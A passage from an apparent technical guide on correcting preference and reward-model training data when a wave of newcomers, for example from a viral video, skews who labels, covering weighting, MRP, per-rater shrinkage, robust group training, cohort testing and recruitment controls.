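The best-known success of MRP is an election forecast. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) used daily polls on the Xbox gaming platform from the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Of the 345,858 respondents, 93% were men and 65% were aged 18 to 29, compared with 47% and 19% of the electorate. The raw answers wrongly pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney.

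Wang and colleagues divided voters into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and their vote in 2008. They took the size of each cell from the 2008 exit polls. On the day before the election, their adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share was 0.6 points from the result. Even for women aged 65 and over, who were very rare on Xbox, the estimate was within a point of the exit poll.

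Much of that success probably came from using party and past vote, which predict a person's next vote very well. Age and gender predict AI preferences far less well. The nearest equivalent to a past vote would be a person's verdicts on a few fixed reference items. An operator could collect these verdicts from every participant on joining and from a random sample of the target population, then weight the participants to match the sample's answers. This method still needs to be tested on preference data.

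MRP also estimates the answer to one question at a time and doesn't produce a weight for each label. It therefore suits a survey or a ranking better than reward-model training, which uses thousands of different comparisons.

### Weights in reward-model training

A training program can use weights by multiplying each label's penalty by its weight:

loss = −Σ w × log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

A label with a weight of 2 then has the same effect as two identical labels. In the running example, the weights move the score gap from +0.10 back to −0.20, so training again favours the shorter answer.

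Developers can use the same loss for other purposes. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights preference data from mixed sources to train specialised reward models, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes lower weights for inconsistent annotators. Neither kind of weight makes the data more representative.

When participants write their own prompts, doubling the weight of an older person's labels also doubles the influence of the prompts that person wrote. This is useful if the operator wants to represent how older people use the chatbot as well as what they prefer, but not if the operator wants to adjust only whose preferences count.

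#### Copying labels from under-represented annotators

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested weighting by duplicating labels. They simulated a population in which half the people were quick to call a tweet offensive and half were slow to. A balanced dataset had six annotators of each kind per tweet. They then removed three of the quick annotators, copied the labels of the remaining three, and trained a text classifier on each version.

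With the unbalanced labels, the classifier's probabilities matched the true share of people who found a tweet offensive less closely. Copying restored the match to about the level of the balanced dataset. The classifier's yes-or-no accuracy hardly differed between the versions, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed both the problem and the fix. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying did not help on the full set of tweets.

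The simulation's conditions were favourable to weighting because the three annotators who remained had exactly the same tendencies as the three who left. An operator can't assume this will be true after a viral video.

#### Weighting real preference labels

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) weighted 57,750 real preference comparisons from 1,394 PRISM participants. They set quotas to match US adults on seven traits, including age, religion and education, then computed a lottery over the 145-person panels that met those quotas. Each participant's weight was their chance of being selected, which was higher for people from scarce groups.

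The team trained one Llama model on the weighted data, another on the unweighted data and a third on the labels of a single panel drawn from the lottery. An AI judge ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed principles that a representative group of Americans had written. The weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, with a 95% interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. The model trained on one panel's labels beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time.

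Sana and colleagues conclude that choosing a representative panel works better than correcting the data afterwards, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They prove that the weighted loss equals the average loss over all the panels in the lottery, so both methods are meant to produce the same demographic balance. The panel's larger gain probably came from something else, such as which 145 people the lottery happened to pick. The panel model was also trained on each comparison about 20 times, while the others were trained on each one twice. Shorter training did not change the order of the models, but a second panel would have been a better test.

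The two-point gain from weighting is also hard to interpret because the weighted version differed from the unweighted one in two ways. It gave each participant equal influence, then applied the demographic weights. Either change could have produced the gain.

### Weights in a ranking

A Bradley–Terry ranking can use the same weighted loss, with r as a model's score. Some rankings already use weights, but to correct for which models are compared rather than for who votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) weights Arena votes by how rarely each pair of models was compared, so that frequent match-ups don't dominate.

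HUMAINE, the study of 28 models by researchers at Prolific, built voters' traits into the formula instead. Petrova and colleagues gave each model a general score θ, plus an adjustment u for every age, ethnic and political group. For one voter, model A's advantage over model B is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

where each u is the sum of the model's adjustments for that voter's three groups. Dividing by √3 keeps three traits together on the same scale as one. The chances of each outcome are

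P(A wins) = exp(η) / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = exp(−η) / Z

where Z is the sum of the three numerators and ν reflects how readily people declare a tie. With evenly matched models and ν at 0.22, about 10% of comparisons end in a tie. As in MRP, partial pooling keeps the adjustments small unless the data support larger ones. To get the final ranking, Petrova and colleagues averaged each model's adjustments using census shares and added the result to θ.

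This method averages scores, whereas post-stratification averages votes, so the two can rank models differently. Suppose 40% of the population choose model A over model B 95% of the time, and the other 60% choose it 15% of the time. Under post-stratification, A gets 47% of the votes and loses. Under this method, A ranks first because the first group's preference is lopsided enough to make A's average score higher. When groups differ only modestly, the two methods give nearly the same answer, as in the running example, where they give 44.5% and 45%.

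An operator who is unsure of the target population can calculate how far the weights would have to move to reverse a result. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) does this for the mix of tasks in a benchmark, and the same calculation works for a mix of people. In the running example after the video, the longer answer loses its lead if the share of people under 30 drops from 75% to below 66.7%. Huang's results also suggest checking for noise first. Among the top ten entries on a software-repair benchmark, the differences in 39 of the 45 pairs were too small to distinguish from noise, and the order of only one pair depended on the target mix of tasks.

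### When newcomers differ from others in their group

All of these methods assume that, within a group, the people who took part resemble those who did not. Wang and colleagues treat each group's respondents as a random sample of that group in the population, which they say is reasonable only when the groups are narrowly defined. A viral video can violate this assumption by attracting people who differ from the rest of their group.

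After the video, two thirds of the participants under 30 are newcomers. Suppose the newcomers choose the longer answer 75% of the time, while established participants under 30 still choose it 60% of the time.

| | Newcomers judge like others their age | Newcomers choose the longer answer 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Support among all participants under 30 | 60% | 70% |
| Support in the whole pool, unweighted | 52.5% | 60% |
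| Support after weighting by age | 45% | 50% |

Weighting by age cuts the error from 15 points to five. Kish's formula still gives an effective sample size of 1,500, because it uses only the weights and doesn't account for the remaining bias. By Meng's measure, which does, a five-point error makes the 2,000 labels about as informative as 100 labels from a random sample.

Splitting the group by join date would reveal the difference between 75% and 60%, but not which figure is closer to the truth. The 45% is correct only if the established participants are typical of people under 30 in the target population. They also chose to take part, and may be less typical than the newcomers. The best way to find out is to ask a small random sample of the target population to judge the same pair.

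Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) first adjusted answers to the Xbox polls for demographics, which still left large swings in support for the candidates. When they also adjusted for party, most of the swings disappeared. Democrats and Republicans of the same age and sex had been answering at different rates as the campaign went on, and few people had changed their minds.

Weighting also assumes that everyone in the target population has some chance of taking part. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) states this as a formal condition for propensity weights. A voting site gets no labels from people who never use chatbots, and giving more weight to reluctant users is only a guess at what non-users would prefer.

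### Whether the method or the traits matter more

Mercer and colleagues at Pew Research Center compared weighting methods on more than 30,000 interviews conducted in 2016 with online opt-in samples from three suppliers. They checked the results against 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys. One method, matching, picks the most similar participant for each member of a reference sample and discards everyone else. Before weighting, the average error was 8.4 percentage points.

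| Method, with 8,000 interviews | Error after weighting on demographics | Error after adding political traits |
|---|---|---|
| Raking | 7.7 points | 6.3 points |
| Propensity weights | 7.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Matching | 7.5 points | 6.0 points |

The choice of traits mattered far more than the choice of method. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity helped most on questions about political engagement, such as voting, where the average error fell from 22.3 points to 10.6. It made the results slightly worse on questions about personal finances.

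Even the best combination removed only about 30% of the error, and more interviews barely helped. With raking on all the traits, going from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average error stayed at 6.3 points. Mercer and colleagues attribute this to differences between participants and the public that the traits did not capture. Pew's later work on bogus respondents suggests that false answers may also have contributed.

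Mercer and colleagues did not test MRP, but Kim included it in a comparison of ten methods, following rules he registered in advance. He drew samples of 50 to 800 people from a Korean survey of media use and used them to make estimates for 14 groups defined by sex and age, such as how many women in their twenties used AI services. As the samples grew, the average error of simple group averages fell from 13.0 points to 4.7, and that of MRP fell from 8.8 to 3.0. With 100 people, MRP was about as accurate as simple averages with 384.

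Raking did no better than simple averages in this test. This was almost inevitable because Kim measured each group separately, and raking mainly corrects the balance between groups. When he removed a group from the sample, MRP could still estimate it from the others, with an error of 11.1 points using 50 people and 4.6 points using 800.

The two studies measured different problems. Kim's samples were random draws from a well-run survey, so his results show that MRP reduces noise in small groups, but they don't show that it removes self-selection. MRP's 95% intervals were also too narrow, containing the true value 86% of the time with 50 people and 82% with 800. Pew's result is more relevant to an operator facing an influx. Recording a trait that explains why newcomers came is likely to help more than a better formula.

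### Heavy contributors

Demographic weights don't correct for a few people supplying most of the labels. Sana and colleagues correct for this separately by dividing each label's weight by the number of labels its contributor gave, a rule they call "one person, one voice".

Suppose 900 people give one label each and ten enthusiasts give 90 each. The enthusiasts choose the longer answer 60% of the time and everybody else 45%. The longer answer is chosen in 52.5% of the unweighted labels, because half of them come from the ten enthusiasts. Weighting each person equally lowers the figure to 45.2%.

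A milder version caps each person's weight at ten labels, which gives a figure of 46.5%. The advantage of a cap in training is that a careful person with 90 labels still counts for more than someone who clicked once and left. Arena limits the number of votes from one internet address, according to Singh and colleagues, but this also restricts people who share an address and does little against someone who can use many.

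Weights that give each person equal influence can make the effect of an influx worse. If 1,000 established participants have given ten labels each and 1,000 newcomers give one each, the newcomers supply 9% of the labels but get half the total influence. An operator who uses per-person weights should therefore calculate them first, then base the demographic weights on each group's share of people, not its share of labels. Each label's final weight is the product of the two. Calculating the demographic weights separately from label counts would correct for the same imbalance twice.

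Reweighting requires a record of who gave each label. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* points out that the Arena data it uses don't identify voters, so one person may have cast many of the votes.

### When nobody recorded demographics

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends collecting annotators' backgrounds so that researchers can apply post-stratification later. If a dataset lacks this information, as with the first wave of Moral Machine visitors, the operator can only weight on what the logs contain, such as country, language or the topic of the prompt.

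Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) reweight feedback by topic in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. Their program groups a chatbot's conversations into topics by text similarity, estimates the share of satisfied users in each topic from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and weights each estimate by the topic's share of all conversations. This keeps coding conversations from counting too much if people with coding problems click more often than people asking for recipes.

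Reweighting doesn't help if unhappy users click more often than happy ones within the same topic. Suppose 1% of conversations get a thumbs-up and 3% get a thumbs-down. Half of all users could be satisfied, with 2% of satisfied and 6% of dissatisfied users clicking. Or 80% could be satisfied, with 1.25% of satisfied and 15% of dissatisfied users clicking. Both cases produce the same counts, so more data of the same kind can't show which is correct.

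Morandi and Viswanathan simulated biased clicks on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. The raw average was off by 25 to 43 points. Versions of their method without outside information about who clicks were off by 22 to 33 points. Adding rough estimates of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

They argue that an operator can get these estimates from the feedback channel. The example above suggests otherwise, since the ratio of clicks depends on the quality of the answers as well as on people's willingness to respond. The operator could get more dependable estimates by taking a small random sample of conversations and asking those users directly to rate the answer. Some would refuse, but the operator would know whom it had asked and could compare their ratings with the unprompted ones.

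## Deciding whether to train on the newcomers' labels

After finding the cause of an influx and screening out careless answers, a developer can discard the newcomers' remaining labels, keep them all, keep them with weights, or train a model that treats groups or individuals separately. A developer who discards them should select by each participant's join date, because a cut by calendar date would also remove labels from established participants who kept working during the influx.

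### Noise against bias

Suppose a project has 10,000 labels from established participants and 30,000 from newcomers on a question that divides people almost evenly. Assume for now that the established participants match the target population. Their labels alone then have a typical random error of 0.5 percentage points. Adding the newcomers halves this to 0.25 points, but if the newcomers' true rate differs by d points, the pooled result moves by three quarters of d. The expected squared errors are

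discard: σ² / n

pool: σ² / (n + m) + (m / (n + m))² × d²

where n is the number of established labels, m the number of newcomer labels, and σ is 0.5 for an evenly split question. Pooling has the lower error when

d < σ × √(1/n + 1/m)

which here is about 0.6 points.

| True gap between the groups | Error if the wave is discarded | Error if everything is pooled | Error with the best possible mix |
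|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 points | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 1 point | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 2 points | 0.50 | 1.52 | 0.49 |
| 5 points | 0.50 | 3.76 | 0.50 |

Real pools often differ by more than 0.6 points. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowd workers moved models' win rates, which are averages over many questions, by about 1.6 points more than chance would explain.

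The last column shows the result when the newcomers' weight is chosen to minimise the error. With a gap of two points, they get 6% of the total influence instead of 75%, and the result is barely better than discarding them. Reducing the weight of all newcomers equally therefore helps only when the gap is small, and the right weight depends on a gap that the developer can't measure precisely. The 0.6-point threshold is also the standard error of the measured gap between the two groups. Pooling is probably a mistake if the measured gap is several times larger than that, but if the gap is smaller than 0.6 points, the data can't show whether pooling is better.

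The threshold rises quickly when labels are scarce. With 100 established labels and 300 from newcomers, pooling helps up to a gap of 5.8 points. Reward-model training usually uses many comparisons with only one or two labels each, and the model learns by generalising between similar comparisons. A developer might therefore discard the newcomers' labels on subjects that established participants have covered thoroughly and keep those on rare subjects. This is only a rough guide, since what a reward model learns on one subject affects its scores on others.

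A small wave is also safer to keep. With 1,000 newcomer labels instead of 30,000, the threshold is 1.7 points.

### When the established participants are unrepresentative

The calculation assumes that the established participants' preferences match the target population's, but they may not. Suppose 50% of the target population prefers the longer answer, compared with 47% of established participants and 51% of newcomers. Discarding the newcomers' labels leaves an error of three percentage points, however many labels the established participants supply. Pooling the labels, 75% of which come from newcomers, gives 0.25 × 47 + 0.75 × 51 = 50%, which matches the target population even though the gap between the groups is about seven times the threshold.

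ChatGPT's users have changed so much since early 2023 that the audience of a popular video could easily resemble today's users more than a pool of labelers recruited back then does.

As with weighting, the developer has to compare each group with a random sample of the target population. If the sample has 1,000 people judging the question, their result has a typical error of 1.6 percentage points. This result is too noisy to replace the other labels, but it would usually reveal a group that was five points off.

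### Correcting for individual raters

Some people give high marks and others low ones. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tests a correction called per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, which leaves the reward model unchanged and fits a line for each person:

rating = a × reward-model score + b

Here b reflects how generous the person is, and a reflects how much of the rating scale the person uses. A line fitted to a few ratings is mostly noise, so PEBS pulls each person's values towards the average:

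a used = ω × person's own a + (1 − ω) × average a

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² measures how much people truly differ and V measures the uncertainty in that person's estimate. The same formula applies to b. This is partial pooling again, applied to a person instead of a demographic group. If people's baselines have a standard deviation of 10 points and individual ratings scatter by 20, then ω for the baseline is 20% after one rating and 80% after 16.

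Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants, who had rated answers on a 100-point scale. One line for everybody gave a typical error of 25.5 points in predicting an unseen rating. PEBS reduced this error by 8.6%, to 23.3 points. Individual lines without the pull towards the average gave an error of 23.7 points. The correction helped 71.9% of participants and hurt the rest. It worked nearly as well when Raj fitted it to earlier ratings and tested it on later ones, reducing the error by 7.6%.

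PEBS corrects for how people use a scale, but not for which answers they prefer. As long as the line relating reward-model scores to a person's predicted ratings slopes upwards, the answer with the higher score also gets the higher predicted rating. The share of pairs in the right order was 68.3% with and without the correction. On MultiPref, which records preferences on an ordered scale instead of continuous ratings, the error fell by only 0.5%. PEBS could therefore help if the newcomers are unusually generous raters, but not if they like longer answers.

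PEBS also needs a stable identifier for each person and at least five ratings from each. With about three ratings, it did worse than using one line for everybody. Many people who arrive through a video will leave before they reach five, and PEBS pulls their few ratings towards an average that mainly reflects heavier contributors. A developer could instead pull newcomers towards the average of their own arrival cohort, though Raj did not test this.

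Raj reports a larger gain from using the corrected scores to relabel comparisons and train a new chatbot. With one model, accuracy on people whose labels were not used in training rose by 12.9 points. Since the correction preserves the order of answers, some of this gain may come from replacing noisy human labels with the reward model's more consistent ones.

Demographic groups were a poor substitute for individual baselines. Of the six traits Raj examined, only gender was reliably related to people's baselines, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

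*ResponseRank* uses another individual difference, working speed. A quick choice often signals a strong preference, but some people are quick at everything, so the method ranks each comparison by speed only against others from the same person or session. In simulations, it matched ordinary training while using 61% to 83% as much data. If a newcomer gives only one label, there is nothing to rank it against, so the method treats it as an ordinary Bradley–Terry label.

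### Training for the worst-served group

Averaging gives the most influence to whichever group supplies the most labels. Max-min training looks for the chatbot that does best by its worst-served group, so the size of each group no longer matters. In the running example, 60% of people under 30 and 30% of people over 30 prefer the longer answer. Ignoring the usual penalty for straying from the original model, the two aims give these results:

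| Aim | How often the chatbot gives the longer answer | People under 30 who get the answer they prefer | People over 30 who get the answer they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average, before the video | Never | 40% | 70% |
| Best average, after the video | Always | 60% | 30% |
| Max-min, before and after | Half the time | 50% | 50% |

The video reverses the chatbot's behaviour under the first aim but has no effect under max-min. This stability comes with a lower average. If the target population is evenly split by age, 50% of people get the answer they prefer under max-min, compared with 55% under the best average.

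#### Max-min training with several reward models

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gave an early version of this method for chatbots. It doesn't require anyone's age or gender, because it finds the groups from the labels:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each suspected group.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that best predicts all of that person's labels.
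3. Retrain each reward model on the labels of the people assigned to it, and repeat until the assignments settle.
4. Train the chatbot, at each step improving its score for the group that is currently worst off.

The developer must choose the number of groups and know which labels came from the same person. One label is weak evidence of which group someone belongs to. In the running example, it would identify the right age group about 65% of the time, even with perfect reward models. Ten labels on similar comparisons would identify it about 84% of the time.

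Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different tastes. Their method sorted all 60 simulated annotators into the correct groups after four rounds. They also found that when the groups were equal in size, a single reward model was 67% accurate for one and 70% accurate for the other. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy rose to 72% for the majority and fell to 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. After a large influx of newcomers, the established participants could be that minority.

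A chatbot trained on the ten-to-one data beat the original model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The max-min chatbot won 57.5% and 60% of the time, respectively. These gains would probably be smaller with real people, whose tastes overlap more than those of simulated annotators given contrasting instructions. *MPO* (2025) adds that max-min training can be unstable and takes a lot of computation, since it needs several reward models as well as reinforcement learning.

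#### Group-robust preference optimisation

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied a similar idea directly to the chatbot, without separate reward models. Their method minimises the largest of the groups' average training penalties:

loss = max over groups g of (average penalty on group g's labels)

The training program gives each group a weight, and raises that weight when the chatbot predicts the group's choices badly. Ramesh and colleagues tested this on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, training a small model to prefer each country's most common answer to a randomly chosen alternative. The model did better for the worst-served country than it did with ordinary training, and the gap between countries narrowed.

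In their artificial data, ordinary weights performed almost as well as the robust method when two groups differed only in size. The robust method's advantage was larger when the groups had also judged different kinds of answers. So if an influx has changed only the groups' relative sizes, the simpler weighting described earlier may be enough.

The method requires a group label for everyone who supplies training data. It also adds the group to the prompt, so the finished chatbot needs a group label for each user too. A setting lets the developer trade some protection for the worst-served group for a better average, but Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose it.

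Careless newcomers could do more harm here than under averaging. Nobody can predict random clicks, so the average penalty for a group of random clickers can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69. The training program would keep shifting weight to that group from people whose preferences it could learn. Newcomers therefore have to be screened before training starts.

Protecting the worst-served group is also a different aim from measuring the target population's average preference. Even that average can be hard to optimise for without information about annotators. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work showing that training the best single chatbot for a mixed population may require annotators' identities or group labels, which datasets often lack.

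### Newer methods

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) extends group-robust training to cover changes in both prompts and labels. Jian and Yang trained on one mix of groups and tested on another, which resembles an influx more closely than the earlier tests do. However, the groups were six clusters of similar texts rather than groups of people, and artificial reward functions supplied the preferences.

Protecting against a changed group mix did little by itself. With one small model, it raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 76.2% under ordinary training to 76.8%. With another, accuracy stayed at 83.4%. Protecting against changed prompts raised the first model's accuracy for that group to 80.4%, and all three protections together raised it to 81.7%. This fits the earlier evidence that prompts can matter more than the mix of people.

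The protection against changed labels is useful when only a narrow majority prefers one answer. It assumes that a share ρ of labels could have favored the other answer, and stops widening the gap between the two answers' scores at log((1 − ρ) / ρ), whereas ordinary training has no such limit. If ρ is 5%, the limit is about 2.9.

Another approach is to give different groups different answers, so that newcomers' labels mainly affect what people like them receive. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, do this with a method called GLHF, which allows groups to overlap, such as women and people over 45. Their guarantee compares the result for each group with the best fixed mix of answers for that group. The method needs only one comparison per person, which suits people who arrive through a video and soon leave. But it also needs a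 record of each person's groups, both during training and when they use the chatbot.

The test used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. James Hoffmann, a coffee expert and YouTuber, had recruited the raters from his audience. According to Maven Analytics' *Great American Coffee Taste Test*, the company Cometeer sent out 5,000 coffee kits in 2023, and people tasted the coffees along with Hoffmann's livestream. Only 759 of the 3,369 said they were female.

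Brodkey and colleagues used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. They scored each method on each group by dividing the average rating of the group's best fixed mix of coffees by the average rating of what the method served. A score of 1 matches the best mix, and higher scores are worse. The worst-served group's score averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with a leading method that learns one mix for everybody. Serving the four coffees at random scored 1.12, so learning one mix from the whole audience left some groups worse off than ignoring the data would have.

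The researchers picked three of the groups, including women, partly because their tastes differed from the average, so the contrast is probably larger than usual. The ratings also come from a single audience, with no earlier pool for comparison.

Other recent methods require different information about annotators. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) uses demographic labels and aims for a reward model that is equally accurate for every group. Equal accuracy isn't enough by itself, because a model could achieve it by doing worse for the group it had served best. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs no identities in the training data. It finds the main ways preferences vary across the crowd, then uses each new user's answers to some questions to estimate where that person fits.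 They tested it on simulated control tasks of the kind used in robotics, so it is unclear how well it would work for chatbots.

If a dataset has no information about annotators, a developer can still train a reward model that predicts a range of scores instead of a single number. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lists this approach as one of the two main families of methods for diverse preferences, alongside methods that use annotator information. Such a model can show that people disagree about an answer, but not whether the newcomers caused the disagreement.

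*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for deciding whose labels to collect, rather than which ones to keep. It uses AI-simulated labels for most comparisons and collects human labels from people whom the simulation represents badly or whom the developer wants to prioritise. Collecting human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. A developer who discards a wave of newcomers' labels could use a similar approach to fill in what is missing.

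### Evidence from real influxes

None of the tests described here compares labels from before and after a real influx.

| Method | Who supplied the preferences | What it needs to know about annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Per-rater shrinkage (Raj) | Real people, with no influx | Stable identifiers and at least five ratings each |
| Max-min (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Simulated annotators and artificial groups | Which labels share an annotator |
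| Group-robust (Ramesh and colleagues) | Artificial groups and national survey results | Group labels, in training and use |
| Three-level robust (Jian and Yang) | Artificial preferences, with a simulated change of mix | Group labels, though the test used clusters of texts |
| GLHF (Brodkey and colleagues) | A livestream audience's ratings and AI-generated ratings, both turned into simulated comparisons | Group membership, in training and use |

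A developer can't choose between these methods on published evidence alone and should test the options on the project's own data.

### Testing by arrival cohort

The test treats established participants and newcomers as separate arrival cohorts:

1. Set aside a fifth of the people in each cohort, with all their labels. Splitting by label instead would put the same person in both training and testing, which makes any model look better than it is.
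2. Train one reward model on the remaining established labels, one on all the remaining labels, and one for each weighting or grouping method under consideration.
3. Train another on a random selection from the combined pool that is only as large as the established set. Comparing it with the established-only model shows the effect of different people without the effect of more data.
4. Repeat each training run several times, since results vary by chance.
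5. Measure every model's accuracy and average penalty separately on each cohort's held-out labels.
6. Compare the models on frozen reference items and on labels from a small representative sample, neither of which they have seen in training.

If adding the newcomers' labels improves predictions for both cohorts, the developer can usually keep them. If it improves predictions for neither, the labels are probably too noisy, and the developer should return to screening. If predictions improve for newcomers but worsen for established participants, that suggests the two cohorts' tastes differ. The developer then has to use the representative sample to judge which cohort is closer to the target population, because the held-out labels can't show this.

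That sample can be fairly small because two reward models agree on most comparisons, and only their disagreements matter. If they disagree on 10% of 1,000 comparisons, one must be right on about 60 of the 100 disputed ones, a difference of two percentage points in overall accuracy, for the result to be unlikely to be due to chance. With 10,000 comparisons, the test can detect a difference of about 0.6 points. Both figures assume that every label comes from a different person, so a sample in which each person judges 20 pairs would need more labels.

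Reference items can be used to check the strength of the reward model's preferences as well as their direction. If 47% of the representative sample prefers the longer answer, the reward model should score it about 0.12 points below the shorter one. A two-point gap in either direction would mean that the model has learned a strong preference where the sample was almost evenly split.

The last comparison should use finished chatbots, because a reward model's accuracy may poorly predict the accuracy of the chatbot trained with it. Raj cites a benchmark of personal preferences on which the rank correlation between the two was only 0.08 to 0.31. A developer could train one chatbot with the newcomers' labels and one without them, then ask the representative sample to compare their answers without knowing which is which.

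## Recruiting so that publicity does less damage

An organiser can avoid much of this work by deciding, before collection starts, who may take part, how quickly newcomers may join and how many labels each person may give. Nobody seems to have tested these controls during a real influx of annotators, so this section relies on projects that used some of them for other reasons, and on arithmetic.

### Defining the target population

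A quota is a share of a population, so the organiser first has to write down which population the data are meant to represent. The description has to be specific enough for a recruiter to know whom to invite and whom to turn away, such as "adults in the United States who used the chatbot in the past month" rather than "our users".

It is easy to overlook an obvious trait when matching a panel to a population. Sana and colleagues matched their panel to US adults on seven traits but selected it from PRISM's whole international pool, so it fitted American statistics on education and religion but included people from other countries.

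Two studies that Anthropic ran at almost the same time give an idea of how much the definition matters. In December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by its AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people took part in a week, and cautions that they were active users who already found AI worthwhile. In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, whether or not they used AI. The pollster YouGov supplied them from its online panel, with quotas in each state for age, gender, education and race.

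In that survey, 64% of people worried about AI causing job losses. The figure was 54% among people who used AI at work every day and 70% among people who did not use it at all. An organiser who had asked only the daily users would have been ten points below the national figure, and asking more of them would not have helped. (The interviews can't be compared with the survey directly, because interviewees raised worries in their own words and survey respondents chose from a list.)

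A precise definition can also go out of date. If the chatbot's users change halfway through the project, the organiser must either keep the old definition or change it and lose comparability with the data already collected.

### Quotas and strata

A quota is a fixed number of places for a group. Once the places for women under 30 are full, other young women have to wait, even if a video sends many more of them. In stratified sampling, the organiser divides a list of the target population into groups and draws people at random from each. This is the better choice for a company with a list of its users, because the company decides whom to ask. Quotas work without a list, but volunteers still fill the places.

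Tight quotas can leave most of a recruitment pool unused. Sana and colleagues required each group's share of the panel to be within a tenth of its target. In a panel of 145, a group that makes up 10% of the population must have 14 or 15 members. Because the panel had to meet quotas for seven traits at once, 145 was the largest they could form from 1,394 people.

Looser requirements exclude fewer people. Community Alignment, the Meta dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, has 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity could include 2,215 of them, leaving out about 39%.

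Newcomers can still fill most of a group that has a quota. Suppose a project has 300 places for women under 30, and most of the women who sign up for them found the project through a video. The mix of ages and genders will meet the quotas, but most of the labels from young women will come from the video's audience. Preventing this requires a separate limit on newcomers.

### Admitting newcomers gradually

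The organiser can put newcomers on a waiting list, admit some each day by lottery, and cap the share of labels they supply. The average label then shifts by no more than that cap multiplied by the difference between the newcomers' average and everyone else's.

Suppose 1,000 established participants each give one label a day. A video brings 3,000 newcomers, whose support for the longer answer is 15 percentage points higher. If everyone may take part, newcomers supply 75% of the labels and the average moves by about 11 points. If newcomers are limited to 10% of the labels, it moves by only 1.5 points. But then only about 111 newcomers can take part each day, so the last of them would wait nearly four weeks for a first task. Many will have lost interest by then, and those who remain will be unusually patient or keen.

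A stricter policy is to admit only long-standing members, as Prolific's temporary join-date filter allowed. This excludes people who are new to the task, and regulars can change how they judge, as Arena's did. A closed pool also shrinks to 54% of its original size after a year if 5% of its members leave each month, and those who remain may resemble the product's current users less and less.

### Limiting each person's labels

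Anthropic's early public dataset contains labels from 115 people, who averaged almost 1,500 comparisons each. The average was 18 in PRISM and 65 in Community Alignment. The median in Community Alignment was 67, so a few enthusiasts can't have supplied most of its labels.

One newcomer who gives 1,500 labels has as much influence as 75 people who give 20 each. A cap on labels per person prevents that, but the organiser then has to find and train more people. Collecting 40,000 labels takes 27 people at 1,500 labels each, or 2,000 people at 20 each. Half an hour's training at $28 an hour, the lowest rate paid for Community Alignment, would cost under $400 for the small group and $28,000 for the large one.

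A low cap also rules out the earlier test for inconsistent individuals, which needs about 190 labels per person.

### Keeping identities with the labels

Every label should carry a code for the person who gave it and the date that person joined. Without this information, an organiser can't enforce a cap, compare arrival cohorts or reweight heavy contributors. Community Alignment links its labels to annotators in this way. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's judgments of the same prompt.

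The main risk of giving each respondent a code is to privacy, though the organiser can reduce it by storing names and payment details separately and issuing new codes for each public release. Respondents do not have to prove their identity to receive a code, which helps because Pew found that asking for names and addresses drove away the more honest respondents. However, one person can open two accounts and receive two codes.

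### Fixing the stopping rules

An organiser who checks the votes after every batch, and stops as soon as the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, may declare a winner when two answers are equally popular. The chance of this is 5% with one check, about 14% with five and about 25% with twenty.

Publicity makes it more tempting to decide when to stop collecting based on the results. An organiser can stop soon after a wave if they like its effect, or carry on until the effect fades if they don't. A rule set in advance, such as "2,000 people or twelve weeks, whichever comes first", removes that choice. Any rule for pausing should depend on who is taking part and how they judge frozen reference items, never on which model is ahead.

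Such rules are inflexible. The deadline may arrive before a scarce group's places are full, or the organiser may have to keep paying for labels after the answer is clear.

### How public-input exercises found their participants

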